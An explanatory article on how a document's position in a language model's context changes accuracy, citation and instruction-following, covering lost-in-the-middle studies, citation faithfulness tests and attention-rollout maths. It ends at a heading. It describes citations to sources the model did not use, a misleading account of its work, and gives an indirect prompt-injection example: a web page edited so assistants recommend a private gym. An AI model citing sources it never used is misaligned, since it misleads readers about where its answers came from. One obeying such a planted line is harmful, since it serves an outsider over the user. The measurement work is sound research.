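# How a source's position in the context window changes how much a language model relies on it

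## What the model reads, in what order, and how reliance is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces the text that follows, a piece at a time. Chatbots, search assistants and coding agents run on such a model and give it text from several sources at once, such as a company's instructions, a person's question, web pages and the output of other software. The model receives this text in some order, and a *position effect* is a change in its output caused only by moving the same text to another place in that order.

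In the best-known study of position effects, Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models answered questions worst when the needed fact was in the middle of a long input, a pattern known as *lost in the middle*. Researchers have since looked for position effects on which sources a model cites and which instructions it follows. A result about one of these outcomes may not hold for the others, so it matters which part of the input an experiment moves and which outcome it measures.

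### One request, from the system prompt to the answer

Suppose a city runs an assistant for questions about its sports facilities, and a resident asks, "When does the Marlow Road pool close this Sunday?"

The model first reads the *system prompt*, in which the city's developers tell it to answer questions about city facilities and to cite its documents. The resident's question follows. The program around the model sends the question to a search engine and pastes in the five pages that come back. The pool's own timetable gives a closing time of 5 pm. A page about a different pool, on Marlow Street, gives 8 pm, and the other three pages cover swimming lessons, ticket prices and a reopening ceremony. The model then requests the city's calendar of closures. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains that a model cannot run such a tool itself. The model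 writes out a request, the surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation, and the model continues. The calendar shows no closure. The model answers that the pool closes at 5 pm and adds a marker pointing to the timetable.

The model receives the messages in a chat as a single sequence of *tokens* (word pieces), even though they appear separately on a screen. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how software converts a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, into this sequence, with special tokens at the message boundaries. For many models, the last special token marks the start of the assistant's message, so the model replies by continuing the sequence. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

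The *context window* is the limit on this sequence. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, defines it as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. Tool definitions, documents and tool results all count toward the limit, which is 1 million tokens on the current Claude models. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, so a fair experiment on position has to hold length fixed.

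Message roles also make the effect of position hard to isolate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an order of priority for conflicting instructions: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The text of an ordinary request follows roughly the same order, since the system prompt comes first and tool results arrive late. Moving an instruction from the system prompt into a tool result therefore changes both its position and its authority, so an experiment that does only this can't separate their effects.

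### Attention, gold documents and the position sweep

A language model passes information between tokens through *attention*. At each of its many layers, the model computes for every token a set of weights over the tokens it may draw on, and mixes in information from each according to its weight. For example, the token for "closes" in the timetable can pick up "Sunday" from a few words earlier. In most language models, a rule called the causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) does not use raw attention weights to measure reliance, because earlier work had found them to be an unreliable guide to what contributes to the output. Most researchers measure reliance without examining the inside of the model, by moving something in the input and observing how the answer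 changes.

The pool assistant uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in which a program searches for documents, places them in the context and has the model answer from them. The timetable is the *gold document*, the one that contains the answer. The Marlow Street page is a *distractor*, which looks relevant but does not contain the answer. A *position sweep* moves one item through several positions while holding everything else fixed.

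*Mixing Matters* (2026) has a clean version of the design. Each question comes with one gold document and nine distractors, and the experimenters build ten prompts that differ only in where the gold document stands. Two further prompts serve as controls. One omits the gold document, which measures how often the model gets the answer right without it. The other contains the gold document alone, which shows whether the model can answer the question at all. From the sweep come two differences:

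- primacy = accuracy with the gold document at the start − accuracy with it in the middle
- recency = accuracy with the gold document at the end − accuracy with it in the middle

Primacy and recency are both positive when the accuracy curve is U-shaped, but not every curve is. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested different positions for the gold document on questions that combine images and text. Accuracy was 45.2 percent with the document first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last, which gives a primacy of 12.9 points and a recency of −3.7. The negative recency is weak evidence that the last position is worse than the middle, since which of the two scored higher varied between models and datasets and could reverse within the margin of error.

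Some researchers prefer a single number. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses a "recency gap", which is recall near the question minus recall at the opening. This is useful for comparing the two ends but leaves out the middle. A model that scores 70, 50 and 70 percent at the start, middle and end has a gap of zero, the same as a model that scores 70 percent everywhere.

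Rahimi and colleagues apply the sweep to single words. They slide a ten-word window along a text so that every word passes through all ten positions. This keeps a word that tends to open sentences from making the first position look important. They then estimate how much each position contributes to the model's prediction of the next word. The profiles barely changed when the researchers scrambled the text (correlations above 0.99), which is good evidence that they reflect position itself. However, the study used four older models and a very short context, and the word just before the predicted one is naturally a strong clue to it. The result does not show how a current model treats text far into a long document.

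### Right, cited or obeyed

*Accuracy*, the share of questions that the model answers correctly, is the oldest measure of reliance. Its weakness is that a model may be able to answer without the source. This is unlikely for a question about a municipal pool's Sunday hours but quite likely for questions drawn from Wikipedia, so experiments also include a prompt without the gold document.

The *citation rate* is the share of answers that cite a given source at least once. In *CITECHOICE*, a study of how a search agent distributes credit among web pages, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) distinguish this rate from the number of citation markers that point to a source. A page can go from one marker to four without changing its citation rate. Single answers are also noisy. When Selvam and Ghosh reran the model on identical input, it switched between citing and not citing the page in question in 15 percent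 of cases.

Researchers measure reliance on an instruction by whether the model follows it. This matters most when the instruction comes from someone who shouldn't be directing the model. For example, an outsider might edit the ticket-price page to include a line telling AI assistants to recommend a private gym. An instruction planted in material that a model reads while doing someone else's task is called an *indirect prompt injection*. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the model follows the planted instruction.

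These measures can easily give different results. The assistant could give the correct closing time, cite the timetable and recommend the gym, and its accuracy and citations would look perfect. But if it never cited the ticket-price page, a count of citations would show no reliance on that page, even though the page had influenced the answer.

### Why a citation does not prove use

The opposite failure, a citation to a source that had no influence, is harder to spot. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also had a causal influence on it. A model asked for Germany's capital can write "Berlin" from memory, having learned it in training, and then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. A reader who follows the link will find Berlin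 there but can't tell whether the model used the document. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of such citations as an unverified assumption.

One way to test whether a model's answer came from a document is to change the document and ask again. If a timetable is changed from 5 pm to 7 pm and the model still answers 5 pm, the answer did not come from the timetable. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused* with facts in retrieved passages, replacing a value everywhere it occurred. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims the researchers could classify came from the model's memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory still carried a citation, although none of the available passages still contained the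 stated value. A standard automatic checker, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at telling claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages.

The percentages depend on how far the falsehood is from the truth. When Abbas and colleagues shifted a date by two to five years, one 7-billion-parameter model drew 4.6 percent of its claims from memory. When they shifted it by more than a century, the share was 16.3 percent. Most claims followed the passages at every setting, so a citation is fair evidence, but not proof, that the model used the source.

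In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) changed which source a model cited without changing its answer. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. For this model, such edits moved the citation without changing the answer on 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of claims in three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and on 2.9 percent in a set based on web pages.

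Khan and Bhuyan also show how such a test can go wrong. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. The model then cited that passage in 79 to 90 percent of cases, but the rate with nothing planted was 100 percent because they had chosen the passage for being cited. The high rate therefore does not show that planting the words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues' much larger estimate, up to 57 percent of citations, came from a test without a no-planting control.

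A study of how position affects citation rates measures which sources the model visibly credits. Testing whether the moved source also shaped the answer requires editing the source and checking whether the answer changes.

### Why live rankings mislead

Selvam and Ghosh recorded a search agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as it answered 129 everyday queries. The agent cited 85.1 percent of the pages that first appeared at *rank* 1, the top of a list of search results, and 66.0, 54.0, 49.8 and 42.8 percent of those that first appeared at ranks 2 to 5. The decline may reflect position, page quality or both. Search engines are designed to rank better pages higher, and Selvam and Ghosh say their raw figures cannot separate the two effects.

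A hypothetical example shows how much page quality alone can affect citation rates. A model that ignores the order of its sources cites good pages 80 percent of the time and weak pages 30 percent of the time. Over 100 searches with five results each, the search engine returns 250 good pages and 250 weak ones, and it usually, but not always, ranks the good pages higher.

| Rank | Good pages at this rank, out of 100 | Citation rate in search order | Expected citation rate in random order |
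|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75% | 55% |
| 2 | 70 | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 50 | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | 30 | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 10 | 35% | 55% |

At rank 1 the rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 percent, and at rank 5 it is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35 percent. The gap is 40 points, even though the model has no position effect. Shuffling each list before the model reads it removes the gap, because every rank then receives, on average, 50 good pages and 50 weak ones, which gives a rate of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent.

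Shuffling the pages still reveals a real position effect. If the same model gave 8 extra points to whichever page came first, the gap between ranks 1 and 5 would grow to 48 points in search order. In random order, the gap would be 8 points, the true size of the effect.

Selvam and Ghosh ran a similar controlled test. They took pairs of pages that supported the same fact and came from the same search, swapped their positions, and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. In the main run of 113 pairs, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by 7.9 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In 56 further pairs, held back for confirmation, the effect was 0.0. The swaps used different pages from the raw ranking and often moved them less far than from rank 1 to rank 5, so subtracting 7.9 from the raw gap of 42.3 does not give the effect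 of page quality. But the raw gap is more than five times the larger of the two average swap effects.

### Three meanings of "position"

Position can mean a place within a document. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer using a model to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages. Position can also mean a document's place among other documents, as in the sweeps and rankings above. The opening line of the last document is early within its document but late in the order of documents.

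With agents, position also reflects the order in which things were read. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* describes this order for the company's coding agent: the system prompt and tool definitions, then standing notes about the project, then the conversation, with every new message and tool result added at the end. The program resends the whole sequence with each request. A file that the agent has just opened is therefore near the end, but thirty steps later it is somewhere in the middle. If the software has meanwhile replaced the history with a summary to save space, the file's text may no longer be in the sequence.

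A higher-ranked search result can come later in the context than a lower-ranked one. Selvam and Ghosh's agent could run up to 15 searches per question, with five results each, so the top result of a later search came after the bottom result of an earlier one. In such a system, the rank 1 result is first in a short list that may be deep inside the context, so a finding about the start of the context window does not carry over to it.

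## Finding a fact in a long context

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well several leading models of the time performed as the position of the relevant information changed. The results are more uneven than the paper's reputation suggests.

### One answer among twenty documents

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, such as who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. For each question, the model received one Wikipedia passage with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 passages without it. The passages without the answer were hard to rule out because a search program had picked the ones that looked most relevant to the question. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions in the list. They counted a response as correct if the right name or phrase appeared anywhere in it. The inputs averaged about 1,500 to 4,400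 tokens for the GPT models, a small fraction of what current context windows can hold.

This is the accuracy, in percent, with 20 documents. The "no documents" and "gold alone" columns are controls.

| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
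| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy varied the most with the position of the gold document, which contains the answer. Accuracy fell by 22.0 points when that document moved from first to tenth place, and was 9.4 points higher with it in last place than in tenth. When the gold document was in tenth or fifteenth place among 19 distractors, the model did worse than with no documents.

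The other models were much steadier. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than 5 points across the five positions, and LongChat-13B showed a primacy effect but no recency effect. All three did better with the documents than without them, wherever the gold document was. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell below its no-documents score partly because that score was so high. LongChat-13B's worst score with documents was lower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but still above the 35.0 percent it got from memory alone.

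For two of the models, the distractors lowered accuracy more than the gold document's position did. Claude-1.3 scored 76.1 percent with the gold document alone and 60.1 percent with it at the best position among 20 documents. The extra documents therefore lowered its score by at least 16.0 points at every position, while a bad position lowered it by at most another 4.2. For MPT-30B-Instruct, the figures are 25.6 and 4.5 points.

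Models may have learned that search results usually come in order of relevance, which could explain the U shape, so Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and stated in the prompt that the order was random. The curve was still U-shaped, as it was when the distractors were randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, although every model scored higher with those. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher than the other models but also did worse when the answer was in the middle. Among the Llama-2 models, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions had a U-shaped curve, while the 7-billion-parameter version favored only the end of the context.

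### Separating length from position

A longer input gives the model more text to search, and it also creates more middle. The results for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window show how the two interact:

| Total documents | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

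Going from 10 to 30 documents cost 3.5 points at the start and 10.1 points in the middle. At the end, accuracy rose slightly. An experiment that reported only the average of the three positions would show a mild decline from 66.8 to 62.7 percent, and a reader would reasonably but wrongly conclude that length hurts a little everywhere. (In this design a longer input also has more distractors, so "length" here covers both.)

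A larger context window did not help by itself. On inputs that fit into both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the 4,000-token and 16,000-token models had almost identical curves, as did Claude-1.3 and its 100,000-token version.

### Looking up a random string

A model that gets a Wikipedia question wrong may have found the right passage and misread it. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues built a task that requires no reading comprehension. The model receives a list of 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs made of random identifiers and has to return the value for a given key. Because the identifiers are random, the model can't answer from memory, and no distractor is more likely to mislead it than any other.

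Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. MPT-30B-Instruct and both versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when the key-value pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens, the GPT-3.5-Turbo version with the larger context window fell to 45.6 percent accuracy at its worst position. With 140 pairs, when the pair was at the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the key instead of giving the value. Such answers would lower its measured accuracy at the first position, but they are little evidence of whether the model could find the pair.

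The researchers then placed the key both before and after the list. Normally the question comes last, so the causal mask prevents the model from using the key while it processes the list. With the key in both places, every model was close to perfect, and the larger-window GPT-3.5-Turbo got every 300-pair example right.

Repeating the question hardly helped with the Wikipedia questions. Accuracy rose slightly when the gold document was first and fell slightly at other positions. One plausible reason is that an identifier matches exactly one line of the list, whereas a question about Nobel Prizes matches all the distractors to some degree, because the search program chose them for their relevance to it. The technique is easy to try, but these results support using it mainly for exact lookups.

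The length of the inputs a model was trained on may also matter. In one further experiment, the accuracy of Flan-UL2, which has a separate component that reads the input in both directions, varied by only 1.9 points across positions on inputs within the 2,048 tokens of its training. On longer inputs, its accuracy also dropped when the fact was in the middle.

### How full the window is

Later studies disagreed about whether lost in the middle exists. Work on inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens tended to find it, while one benchmark with inputs of around 100,000 tokens did not. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, argue that these studies used the wrong ruler. An input of 32,000 tokens fills one model's window completely and another's only to a quarter. They therefore measure relative length:

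relative length = tokens in the input ÷ tokens in the model's context window

Veseli and colleagues tested six open models, with context windows of 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, on very short puzzles. In one puzzle, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. Retrieval questions could be answered from a single statement in the text (is Julie younger than Julian?), while reasoning questions required combining two statements (is Samantha younger than Julian?). They placed each puzzle at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the total length from 6 to 100 percent of the model's window.

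When the input filled up to about half the context window, accuracy was higher for facts at the start or end than in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage at the start shrank, but the one at the end remained. On retrieval questions, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, so the U-shaped curve became one that rose toward the end. When its window was full, for instance, Llama-3-70B was most accurate for facts at the end and least accurate for facts at the start.

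The lost-in-the-middle effect can therefore disappear because models get worse with facts at the start, as happened here, rather than better with facts in the middle. *HELMET (2024)*, a benchmark that placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, reports a similar result. The models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start.

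The 50 percent threshold should be treated with some caution. Within one model, a fuller window also means a longer input, so only comparisons between models can separate the effect of relative length from that of absolute length. Half a window is about 4,000 tokens for the models with the smallest windows in the study and 64,000 for those with the largest, a wide enough range to make the comparison interesting. But the study covers only three window sizes, none near the million tokens of many current models. If the pattern carried over to those models, which is untested, a 100,000-token input would fill only a tenth of the window, and they would still be worst at finding facts in the middle of the input.

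### Perfect scores near the limit

*Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (McKinnon, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model with a million-token window, and found no position effect. McKinnon, who works at Google, inserted 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals throughout the transcript of the television series *Friends*. In one, Monica says her favorite ice cream flavor is honey lavender. He then asked 26 questions about the snippets, and the model answered all of them correctly at each of seven context lengths, from 13 to 92 percent of its limit.

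A perfect score on 26 questions is strong evidence against a position effect as large as GPT-3.5-Turbo's. That model was right only 54 percent of the time when its gold document was in tenth place. A model with that accuracy in the middle third of the transcript would answer all of the roughly nine questions there correctly less than once in 200 tries. The score doesn't rule out a small effect. Even if the answers were independent, 26 out of 26 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 11 percent, and there was little more than one question for each point in the transcript. McKinnon also sent all the questions in a single request, so the answers may not have been independent.

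The task was also easier than the 2023 one. Each inserted fact was unique, and McKinnon notes that he did not include competing or conflicting facts. A fair comparison with Liu and colleagues' test would need nineteen other scenes in which someone talks about ice cream. When a model scores 100 percent at every position, the test may be too easy to reveal differences between positions.

In a simple control test in *TimeStampEval (2025)*, GPT-4.1 models did not retrieve a hidden fact consistently across formats and questions. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's statement that the models could retrieve such a fact at all positions up to 1 million tokens. The question answered most accurately was about something in the last third of the transcript.

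Models that have largely overcome the "lost in the middle" problem can still get worse as inputs get longer. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance (2026)* reports this pattern in newer models. On a dataset for detecting depression, accuracy fell to around 50 to 53 percent when inputs exceeded about 70,000 tokens. GPT-5 still had a precision of 95 percent, meaning that it was nearly always right when it reported depression. Moving important text to the start or end of the input is not an obvious fix for this kind of failure, since the task may depend on details throughout the input.

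### Questions that need several facts

In a context of 20 documents, one gold document can be in any of 20 positions. Two can occupy 190 combinations of positions, three can occupy 1,140, and four can occupy 4,845. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, and the distance between the facts becomes another variable.

Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, studied this with *multi-hop* questions, which require a model to combine information from two to four "gold" documents. For each number of gold documents, they tried eight or nine placements, with the gold documents either adjacent or separated by distractors. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter MPT model generally did better when the gold documents were adjacent. But the adjacent placements included pairs at the very start and very end of the list, so some of the advantage may have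 come from being at the ends rather than from being adjacent.

Baker and colleagues also tried two remedies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved both models' accuracy in most settings but did not remove the differences between positions. Replacing the documents with short summaries made the curve flatter but lowered overall accuracy, probably because the summaries left out needed details.

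Early studies of the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably, tested models that are now old. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial and six open models on the LongPiBench benchmark. Most were more robust to the lost-in-the-middle effect, but the spacing between relevant pieces of information still affected their results, an influence that a test with one hidden fact can't detect.

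The spacing effect is not universal, though. In *Needle Threading (2024)*, models had to look up the values of as many as 25 keys at once. Gemini 1.5 Flash did equally well whether the keys were clustered or scattered. The length of the context mattered far more than the number of keys, and several models fell below 20 percent accuracy as they approached their context limits. But these lookups are independent of each other. Distance probably matters more in multi-hop questions, where the model may need the first fact to identify the second.

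Much of the effect of position on reasoning seems to come from failing to find the facts in the first place. Veseli and colleagues found that when Qwen-2.5-32B got the retrieval question right, it also got the matching reasoning question right 82 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when it got the retrieval question wrong. Across the six models, reasoning accuracy after a retrieval failure was between 35 and 52 percent, on yes-or-no questions where random guessing would average 50 percent. When retrieval succeeded, position made much less difference to reasoning, and for some models almost none. This evidence is a correlation, and puzzles with an easy retrieval question could also have an easy reasoning question, but Veseli and colleagues kept the complexity equal within each dataset to make this less likely.

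Facts can also be hard to find because the text never states them plainly. *SCOUT (2026)* says near-perfect scores on hidden-fact tests create an illusion that the long-context problem is solved. It cites one benchmark on which accuracy drops sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the key information is implicit, and another on which models fail to combine evidence from across a document.

### A weak spot every few tokens

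So far, "position" has meant the start, middle or end of the context. In *Periodic Weak Spots*, published at the end of September 2026, Zhu, Yi and colleagues found that position also matters on a much finer scale in the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 models. Most of the researchers worked at ByteDance.

As a model reads, it stores internal numbers called keys and values (unrelated to the identifier pairs above), which later tokens need in order to attend to earlier ones. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with the input and can take up a lot of memory. DeepSeek-V4 saves memory by compressing groups of neighboring tokens into fewer entries, with a new group starting every four tokens. A token's *phase* is its place relative to these starting points, calculated as the remainder when its position is divided by four. A fact that begins at token 60,000 has phase 0. Adding one token anywhere before the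 fact moves it to phase 1.

Zhu and colleagues gave the models 128,000-token prompts with about 16,000 key-value pairs and asked for a value near the middle. They sorted the prompts by phase and kept the average and spread of the pair's position the same for each phase, so the lost-in-the-middle effect can't explain any difference between phases. In the models without final training for chat and other tasks, accuracy differed by up to 40.2 points between the best and worst phases. The gaps were smaller but still large in the finished V4 models. They were smallest in the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which starts a group every two tokens, but accuracy was still higher at every even position than at any odd one.

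The same effect appeared in code completion. The researchers asked a DeepSeek-V4 model to continue a line of DeepSeek's own code where the correct next token was "8" and a plausible wrong one was "32". They lengthened a decorative comment at the top of the file, far from that line, by one equals sign at a time. The model's preferred token switched between "8" and "32" with every two signs added.

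To test whether compression caused the periodic pattern, Zhu and colleagues trained a family of small models from scratch, with and without it. Every compressed model had the pattern, with gaps of up to 78 points, while the uncompressed models had gaps of at most 6.1 points. One compressed model nearly matched its uncompressed counterpart in average accuracy but scored 9.9 percent at its worst position, compared with 58.4 percent for the counterpart.

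Group boundaries that separate a key from its value can't fully explain why accuracy varies by phase. In a model with groups of eight tokens, only one phase in eight splits the pair, yet accuracy varied by more than 50 points among the other seven. The researchers disabled parts of the attention mechanism one at a time and found that different parts mattered for different phases. They do not claim to have found the full cause in large models.

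An ordinary position sweep on such a model can therefore be misleading. If the prompts for the start, middle and end happen to put the fact at different phases, a difference between their results may be due to phase alone. Repeating each prompt with a few extra filler tokens in front, and averaging the results, would fix this.

### Scores for current models

Public tests that vary a fact's position in the context are hard to find for the strongest models of late 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), and there may be none. The long-context scores available for their close predecessors are grouped by context length.

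According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's system card lists scores for Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test in which a model has to trace connections through a large network. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on inputs from the 256,000-token set and 79.4 on those from the 1-million-token set. The older Opus 4.8 dropped from 85.9 to 68.1. Both models still do much worse on longer inputs when they have to follow a chain of facts.

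OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on a retrieval test called MRCR. As Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context*, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. It then has to reproduce one particular poem, say the second. The score depends on how closely the model's text matches the original. In the version with eight such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8 percent on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100.0 and 96.3 percent on the same ranges.

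A score of 100.0 rules out a position effect on that test, but a score of 96.3 is compatible with a sizable one. If the test asked for each of the eight poems equally often, a model could reach that average by scoring 100 percent on seven of them and about 70 percent on the eighth.

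## Why the architecture favours the start and the end

Liu and colleagues found U-shaped curves in models from several developers, so a shared cause is plausible. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, the causal mask shifts influence toward the start of the context, while the residual connection, which carries a token's own representation forward, keeps some influence at the end. The mathematics is simple enough to do by hand for four tokens, but its implications for a trained model's answers are much less clear.

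### Two layers by hand

A token's *representation* is a long list of numbers that the model updates at every layer. Each update combines the old representation with information from other tokens, which the model collects through attention.

The attention matrix A shows which tokens draw on which. Row i gives the weights that token i places on each token, and each row adds up to 1. The causal mask makes every entry for a later token zero. If each of four tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, A looks like this:

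| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 draws on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 draws on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 draws on | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 draws on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

To include the residual connection, let λ be attention's share of the new representation. A layer then passes on influence according to

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was. With λ = 1 there is only attention, and with λ = 0 nothing moves between tokens. For a stack of T layers, the matrices multiply, with the last layer on the left:

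P = R_T × … × R₂ × R₁

Each row of P gives the share that each input token contributes to one token's final representation. The model predicts the next word from the last token's representation, so the last row gives each token's influence on that word. This calculation is called *attention rollout*.

Take two layers with attention alone (λ = 1). After the first layer, token 1 makes up all of token 1, half of token 2, a third of token 3 and a quarter of token 4. In the second layer, token 4 draws a quarter of its new representation from each of these, so the final influences are:

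- token 1: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.521
- token 2: (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.271
- token 3: (1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.146
- token 4: (1/4) ÷ 4 = 0.063

This bias is purely primacy, and it comes entirely from stacking layers, since a single layer would have given every token 0.25. By the second layer, tokens 2, 3 and 4 already contain some of token 1, so token 4 receives more of token 1 through each of them.

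Now set λ = 1/2. Multiplying R by itself gives ¼I + ½A + ¼A². In other words, a quarter of the influence skips attention in both layers, half goes through attention once, and a quarter goes through it twice. The last row becomes:

- token 1: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.521 = 0.255
- token 2: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.271 = 0.193
- token 3: ¼ × 0 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.146 = 0.161
- token 4: ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.063 = 0.391

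The result is a U shape. The first term contributes only to token 4, because no other token can reach token 4's final representation without going through attention.

### Attention alone collapses onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with a causal mask and no residual connection, the first token's influence on every other token approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. In the four-token example, it reaches 99.7 percent after ten layers.

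The architecture favours the start because influence can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention weights come from *softmax*, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. As long as the scores stay within fixed bounds, every token gives token 1 a weight of at least ε in every layer. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so it gives no weight to later tokens. The influence of token j shrinks at least as fast as (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where t is the number of layers, so the guaranteed rate of decay is higher for later tokens.

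Limiting how far back each token can attend slows the collapse but does not prevent it, because the first token's influence still reaches later tokens in several steps. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, the influence collapses onto those K tokens as a group.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight. Even when the training data favored no position, the networks did better when the answer came early, and this advantage grew with more layers. A full U shape appeared only when the training data favored both ends, which suggests that training is a second cause.

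Large trained models have dozens of layers and still rely heavily on recent text. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this does not match their theorem and left the mismatch as an open problem.

### Three forces

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by putting the residual connection back in. In its account, the causal mask moves influence toward the start, so adding a layer can never reduce the total share of influence held by any opening stretch of text. A stronger residual connection (a smaller λ) and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens both move influence toward the end.

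These results require that later tokens never place a larger share of their attention on an opening stretch than earlier tokens do. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that this condition nearly held for the averaged attention patterns of the trained models they examined. Violations made up at most one in a million comparisons in one group of models and about 0.42 percent in the other.

The two groups differ in their *positional encoding*, the part that makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. *ALiBi* lowers the attention score by a penalty equal to the distance between the tokens times a slope m. If m is 0.69, each additional token of distance halves the weight. Adding this penalty to the example with two layers and λ = 1/2 changes the influences to 0.080, 0.126, 0.207 and 0.588, so they rise steadily toward the end instead of forming a U shape.

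With ALiBi, the most influential token can also come before the last one. With the same penalty but no residual connection, the influences are 0.185, 0.236, 0.295 and 0.284, with the peak at token 3. Wu and colleagues derived a general formula for attention-only networks, which puts the peak about (layers − 1) ÷ (e^m − 1) tokens back from the end. At this slope, each additional layer moves the peak back by one token.

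The Llama and Qwen models encode position with *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE. Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, RoPE rotates each vector by angles proportional to its token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Each vector consists of many pairs of numbers, which rotate at different speeds. Wu and colleagues analyzed the case in which a model relies on the slowest pair, which rotates by about one ten-thousandth of a radian per token. In that case, attention also weakens with distance, but much more gently than with ALiBi.

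The three forces do not guarantee a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the last token attends almost entirely to the middle one, which attends almost entirely to itself. After a moderate amount of mixing, the middle token has 84 percent of the influence. Whether a model has a U-shaped profile therefore depends on its attention weights and on λ.

### When influence collapses

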